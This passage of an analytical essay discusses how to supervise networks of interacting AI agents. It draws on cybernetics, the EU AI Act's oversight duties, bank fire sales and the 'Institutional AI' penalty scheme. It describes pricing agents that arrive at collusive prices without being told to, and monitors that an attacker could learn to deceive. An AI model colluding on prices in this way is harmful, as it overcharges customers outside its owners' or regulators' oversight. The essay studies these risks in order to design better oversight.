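A network can also regulate itself very well towards a goal that people don't want. Suppose the two lamp retailers, whose competitive price is £40, each have an ultrastable pricing system that tries a new rule whenever the retailer's profit falls below £2,000 a day. At £40 each retailer earns only £1,800, so both systems keep searching. If the retailers charge the same price, the systems can stop only when that price is between £50 and £60. Nobody has told the systems to collude, and each profit limit looks like an ordinary business target, but together the limits rule out the competitive price.

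Viability has the same limitation. An organisation can be good at surviving and still harm its customers, and Beer's five functions would help a cartel survive as much as they would help a hospital.

*Second-order cybernetics*, which Heinz von Foerster developed, addresses this problem by including the observer in the system. An ordinary regulator acts on the world according to some rule. A second-order regulator looks at how that rule has performed and decides whether to replace it. Wang and colleagues write this as

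*R*′: *H* → *K*(*R*)

where *H* is the performance history of the first regulator *R*, and *K*(*R*) is the set of rules it could use. At the retailer, *R* might be the rule for discounts, *H* a year of sales and complaints, and *R*′ the owners' annual decision about whether to keep the rule. Telukunta and colleagues apply the same idea to human oversight, and recommend measuring how well the overseers themselves respond to alarms and practice drills.

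This makes goals visible and open to revision, but it doesn't determine who should choose them. Beer says that observers attribute purposes to a system, and may see different ones. In one project, he found as many purposes for a health service as there were groups with an interest in it. In Chile, he assumed that System Five was the president, but Allende told him it was the people. That answer expresses a democratic ideal but doesn't explain how the people would convey what they wanted over a telex network.

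The second-order regulator also has its own goal, which raises the question of who regulates it. Adding more levels of software doesn't answer that question, because each new level needs a standard for judging the one below. The chain has to end with people who can explain their choice and can be replaced. The retailer could let its agents propose new limits but not adopt them. It could also record who approved each change and review the limits on fixed dates, so that small revisions don't add up unnoticed.

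These precautions protect the owners' goals better than anyone else's, because the customers are not represented in either firm's System Five. With lamps at £55 each, the owners of both firms might review their limits every month and find no reason to change them.

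## Laws and institutions that supervise the network

The lamp retailers' customers have no say in either firm's limits, so someone outside both firms, such as a public authority with the right powers, would have to protect them. The best-known AI law, however, mostly assigns duties for one system at a time.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight is in Article 14 and covers only *high-risk* AI systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, listed in the Act's Annex I, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and police work, listed in Annex III. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

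- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

Each item on this list concerns a single high-risk AI system, and none requires anyone to see what several systems do together or to stop them together. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 adds a second person to oversee the same component. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration.

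Most of these duties wouldn't apply to the garden furniture retailer, because Annex III doesn't list furniture pricing or stock ordering. But it covers systems that allocate work based on people's individual behaviour. If the delivery agent assigned jobs to drivers based on their past conduct, it would probably count as high-risk. The law would then require someone to oversee that agent, but not the combination of all three agents.

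A supplier could sell all three agents as one system, and the overseer's powers would then extend to all of them, so the system's boundary matters here as it did for the factory line and its quality inspector. But many companies will buy their agents from different suppliers and connect them afterwards.

Other parts of the Act do mention interactions. Under Annex IV, the provider's technical documentation must describe how a system interacts with other AI systems, where this applies. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from interacting with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, as happened with the simulated police patrols. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, "where relevant", to analyse how they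 interact with other AI systems. Recital 155, which explains the purpose of this rule, includes interactions with other devices and software in that analysis.

These provisions go further than Article 14, but they still make each provider responsible for its own system. If the supplier of a pricing agent discovered that its agent reacts badly to another company's purchasing agent, it could change its own product or warn its customers, but Article 72 gives it no authority over the other product. The provisions' effect also depends on when an analysis of interactions is "relevant", which the Commission could settle in the guidance on monitoring plans that it has to publish by 2 September 2027.

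### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Some papers from 2026 give August 2026 as the date when Article 14 takes effect, which was the original date for most high-risk systems.

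Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption also treats each system separately. If a bank introduces a credit-scoring system in 2027 and connects five new agents to it in 2029, the bank's network has changed a great deal, but the design of the scoring system may not have changed, so on a plain reading it could remain exempt.

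### A fire sale among sound banks

Financial regulation had a similar gap before the 2008 crisis. Regulators concentrated on whether each bank was sound, but banks that each protect themselves can together cause a crisis.

Suppose ten banks each own £100 billion of the same bonds and have £6 billion of capital (assets minus debts). A rule requires capital of at least 5% of assets. The bonds then lose 2% of their value, so each bank has £98 billion of bonds and £4 billion of capital, or 4.1% of assets. To get back to 5%, each bank has to sell £18 billion of bonds and use the money to repay debt. Assume every £100 billion of sales lowers the price of the remaining bonds by 1%.

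| Stage | One bank has to sell: its bonds and capital | All ten have to sell: each bank's bonds and capital |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2% loss | £98.0 billion and £4.00 billion | £98.0 billion and £4.00 billion |
| After the first sale | £79.9 billion and £3.86 billion | £78.6 billion and £2.56 billion |
| After the second sale | £77.1 billion and £3.83 billion | £49.8 billion and £1.16 billion |
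| When the sales end | £76.6 billion and £3.83 billion | £7.8 billion and £0.39 billion |

A bank that sells alone loses another £0.17 billion. When all ten sell, each loses another £3.6 billion, nearly twice the original loss. The first sale of £18 billion makes a second one necessary, of £2.7 billion if the bank sells alone and £27.4 billion per bank if all ten sell. The second sale is therefore 0.15 times the size of the first in one case and 1.5 times in the other, though the bank and the rule are the same. A supervisor who looked at only one bank would have good reason to approve its sales.

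A supervisor of the whole system could lower the requirement from 5% to 4% for every bank. No bank would then have to sell, because each still has 4.1%. But this would leave the banks with a thinner margin, since a further fall of just over 4% would wipe out all their capital. The supervisor also has to set the requirement high enough in good years to leave room to lower it in bad ones.

### What system-wide supervision has achieved

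After 2008 many countries introduced this kind of adjustable requirement, called a countercyclical capital buffer. They also began to test how banks would cope if the same shock hit many of them at once, and created bodies to watch the financial system as a whole. The European Systemic Risk Board, which began work in 2011, can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot give orders, while the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the British buffer itself.

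A 2017 study of 119 countries by Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven found that credit, especially to households, tended to grow more slowly where governments used system-wide tools more. The link was weaker in countries with open financial markets, where borrowers could turn to foreign lenders. These results are encouraging, but slower credit growth is only an indirect sign of safety.

In March 2020, when the pandemic reached Britain, the Financial Policy Committee cut the buffer from 1% to zero. The large banks stayed sound and kept lending. But the government also guaranteed many loans and the central bank provided cheap funding, so nobody can say how much the buffer contributed.

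A fire sale occurred outside the banks in Britain in September 2022. Government bond prices fell sharply, and pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to the bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which lowered prices further. The Financial Policy Committee had examined the risks of such borrowing in 2018, so a body that watches the whole system can know about a weakness and still not remove it in time. The sales ended after the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds.

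A central bank can create money to buy what everyone else is selling, but no institution can absorb a flood of unwanted orders, messages or price changes from a network of AI agents. Bank supervisors also know which firms they supervise and can add up their holdings in pounds, whereas an authority for AI agents would often not know which agents exist and would have no common unit for measuring how much one influences another. A bank's capital requirement can stay meaningful for years, but an agent's behaviour may change with its next update.

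The comparison is most useful for shared dependence. Firms that use the same AI model resemble banks that own the same bonds, because a single fault can affect all of them at once. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that failures in widely used models may be correlated for this reason. Even without a theory of how agents interact, an authority could start with a register of which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on which models.

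### Supervision by companies and platforms

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents includes a principle of *multi-agent stability*, meaning resistance to failures caused by interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and cascades. The report makes companies mostly responsible for observing the network. It recommends that developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and that companies deploying agents test them together even if each has passed on its own. It also recommends that firms sharing models or infrastructure test across deployments.

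One existing practice is to limit the number of levels of delegation between agents. If an agent and each of its helpers may create three helpers, three levels of delegation produce up to 39 helpers and four levels produce up to 120. A firm can enforce this limit without predicting what any agent will do. Joint tests of rival firms' agents are harder to arrange, because companies want to keep their systems secret.

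The companion report bases its advice mainly on companies' own practices, government guidance and early research, and describes multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles in the field. Agreement among so many contributors is good evidence that they take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the recommended measures work. The principle also doesn't create a public supervisor with the power to act if companies fail to cooperate.

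Reid and colleagues are more specific about who can act when a firm's agents interact with those of other firms. If the retailer sells through an online marketplace, its pricing agent interacts with rivals' agents under shared rules, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance. The marketplace may be able to see all the prices and suspend a seller, but the retailer cannot inspect or stop a rival's agent. On the open internet, the retailer can restrict how its purchasing agent deals with unknown suppliers, or rely on public infrastructure and whatever shared rules emerge.

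Reid and colleagues make the useful point that not every firm could control its network by trying harder. Where no existing organisation can deal with a risk, they describe the gap and leave governments to decide whether to fill it. Their framework for analysis draws on published research and consultation with people in industry, but they did not test whether one arrangement is safer than another. They also set aside cases in which people break agreed rules. A marketplace would have to deal with those cases from the start, since a seller may gain by cheating.

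### Rules with automatic penalties

A second paper titled *Institutional AI* presents the general scheme behind the market experiment in which penalties reduced collusion. The scheme keeps the rules separate from the agents, in a public document that lists what agents must not do. A program called the Oracle checks their actions and messages against this document, and another, the Controller, imposes penalties. In one version, an agent that keeps breaking the rules is warned, then fined, then suspended, and it can return to active status through good conduct. Human regulators follow all this on dashboards, and a permanent log lets others check what happened.

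Because the scheme uses only outward behaviour, it needs no access to the inside of any model. It works by changing what pays:

*payoff under the rules* = *original payoff* − *penalty*

If the penalty for breaking a rule is larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking it, obedience is the better choice whatever the agent's goals. This is useful when nobody can verify those goals. But the designers have to choose the right outcome to protect, and the paper defines it as the one that maximises the players' total payoff. If the only players are the two lamp retailers, that outcome is a price of £55, which maximises their combined profit. Taken literally, the formula would then punish a retailer for charging less. The designers can avoid this by counting customers as players, so they must decide whose interests matter before they set the fines.

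Suppose the £55 price is banned. Each retailer earns £225 a day more at £55 than at £40, so a fine above £225 for each detected day is enough to deter collusion if the Oracle detects every day of it. If it detects one day in four, the fine has to exceed £900. The Oracle also has to tell collusion from an ordinary rise in costs. In the lamp model, if the cost of a lamp rose from £10 to £32.50, £55 would be the competitive price. An Oracle that had data on prices but not costs would fine both retailers for competing normally.

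The paper also argues that its approach scales better than checking agents. Checking 100 agents means examining 4,950 pairs, whereas a regulator could verify one set of rules and then track only the 100 agents. The fire sale contradicts part of this argument, because the 5% rule was harmless when one bank had to sell and disastrous when ten did. A regulator therefore cannot verify a rule once and assume that it will remain safe for any number of agents.

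The main evidence so far is the *Institutional AI* market experiment. It is a reasonable first test, and the framework paper describes plans for others on false news and credit markets. But a simulated market has no lawyers, no hidden messages on another platform, and no firms that can move to a market with weaker rules.

### Acting before harm is certain

Any supervisor also has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Kolt and colleagues draw three principles from the study of complex systems such as epidemics and financial markets. Governments should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, they should keep revising their rules as they learn, and they should act on incomplete evidence where harm could spread quickly, because complete evidence may come too late.

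They argue that the harm from delay can multiply as it spreads, while the losses from an early precaution usually just add up. Suppose a fault in a pricing tool used by 1,000 retailers affects one of them at first, and the number doubles every day. Each affected retailer loses £10,000. Pausing the tool ends the problem but costs every retailer £500, or £500,000 in total. The regulator suspects a fault on day 3 and will know for certain by day 9.

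| How the fault spreads | Retailers affected by day 3 | Retailers affected by day 9 | An early pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number doubles every day | 8 | 512 | About 9% |
| One more retailer every day | 4 | 10 | About 89% |

The regulator should act on a fault that doubles daily even though it will usually be wrong, but it should be nearly certain before acting on one that spreads slowly. So Kolt and colleagues are right that demanding proof can be a harmful mistake, but following their advice requires recognising how the fault is growing. On day 3 the regulator has only a few observations and may have missed some affected firms. A regulator that acts at a 9% chance will also order about ten needless pauses for each useful one, and the retailers may stop cooperating.

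An early intervention can have effects that multiply. Hospitals or delivery firms may depend on the tool that the regulator pauses, much as trading halts in individual shares disrupted the funds that held them. Kolt and colleagues say the cost of acting early is often linear, so a regulator would have to check whether that holds in each case. They leave applying their principles to particular settings to later research.

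They also argue that manual human oversight may not work at the scale required, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "reasonably foreseeable" effects, when failures in complex systems are hard to foresee. This criticism is only partly fair, because the full definition also mentions effects that can spread at scale across the value chain. But the definition concerns the capabilities of general-purpose models, and does not cover a crisis that arises from many ordinary systems together.

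Rules that are easy to revise can also become weaker, since governments may change them in response to lobbying as well as new knowledge. Kolt and colleagues expected the AI Act to be difficult to amend, yet the EU amended it and postponed Article 14's human oversight duty before that duty had ever applied. In the United States, President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025.

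### The dangers of a powerful supervisor

An authority that could stop any network of agents would have great power over the economy. A government could use it to favour some companies or to silence critics who rely on AI tools. One precaution is to have one body watch the network and another approve any order to stop it. Such orders could also expire after a few days unless a court extends them. Courts have limited financial supervisors before. In 2016 a US judge overturned a decision to place the insurer MetLife under stricter supervision, partly because the supervisors had not considered what it would cost.

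To tell whether £55 is a fair price for a lamp, the supervisor would also need confidential data on what each retailer pays for lamps. If this data leaked to the retailers, it would make collusion easier, because each could work out what the other would accept. The supervisor could reduce this risk by collecting the data only when prices look suspicious, but it would then notice some problems later.

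A single supervisor can also fail in ways that affect every firm it oversees. If it monitors 1,000 firms with one program, an attacker who learns to deceive that program can deceive it at every firm. A mistaken order to all firms can make them act at the same moment, as the capital rule did in the fire sale. The supervisor's staff may also lose their skills during long quiet periods, as other overseers of reliable systems do. Several supervisors with different methods would make fewer identical mistakes, but each would see less of the network, and they would have to agree on who acts in an emergency.

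### Resilience as an alternative

Another approach is to make society better able to withstand failures, whatever their cause. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, institutions have more time to learn from small failures, and there is less reason to take drastic action on weak evidence. They still urge institutional reform.

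A great advantage of resilience over supervision is that nobody has to recognise the problem in time. If each of the ten banks had started with £8 billion of capital instead of £6 billion, it would still have had 6.1% after the bonds lost value, and no fire sale would have begun. The furniture retailer could keep spare stock and a recent copy of its price list, which staff could restore in a few minutes. None of these measures requires a model of the agents or access to anyone else's data.

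Firms pay for spare capacity all year, but much of the benefit may go to others. A bank that holds extra capital protects its rivals from its own forced sales, so without a rule it will probably hold too little. Backup plans can also depend on one another. Suppose 100 retailers all intend to call the same courier company if their delivery agents fail, and the company has room for 20 of them. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but a fault in an agent they all use would leave 80 retailers without deliveries. Somebody has to compare the plans to find this out, which is a modest form of network supervision.

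Resilience does little for the people paying £15 too much for a lamp, because nothing has broken down. A competition authority is better placed to help them and can often already demand cost data. However, competition law generally prohibits agreements between firms, not high prices that each firm chose independently. If the two pricing agents never communicated, the authority might need new powers before it could act.
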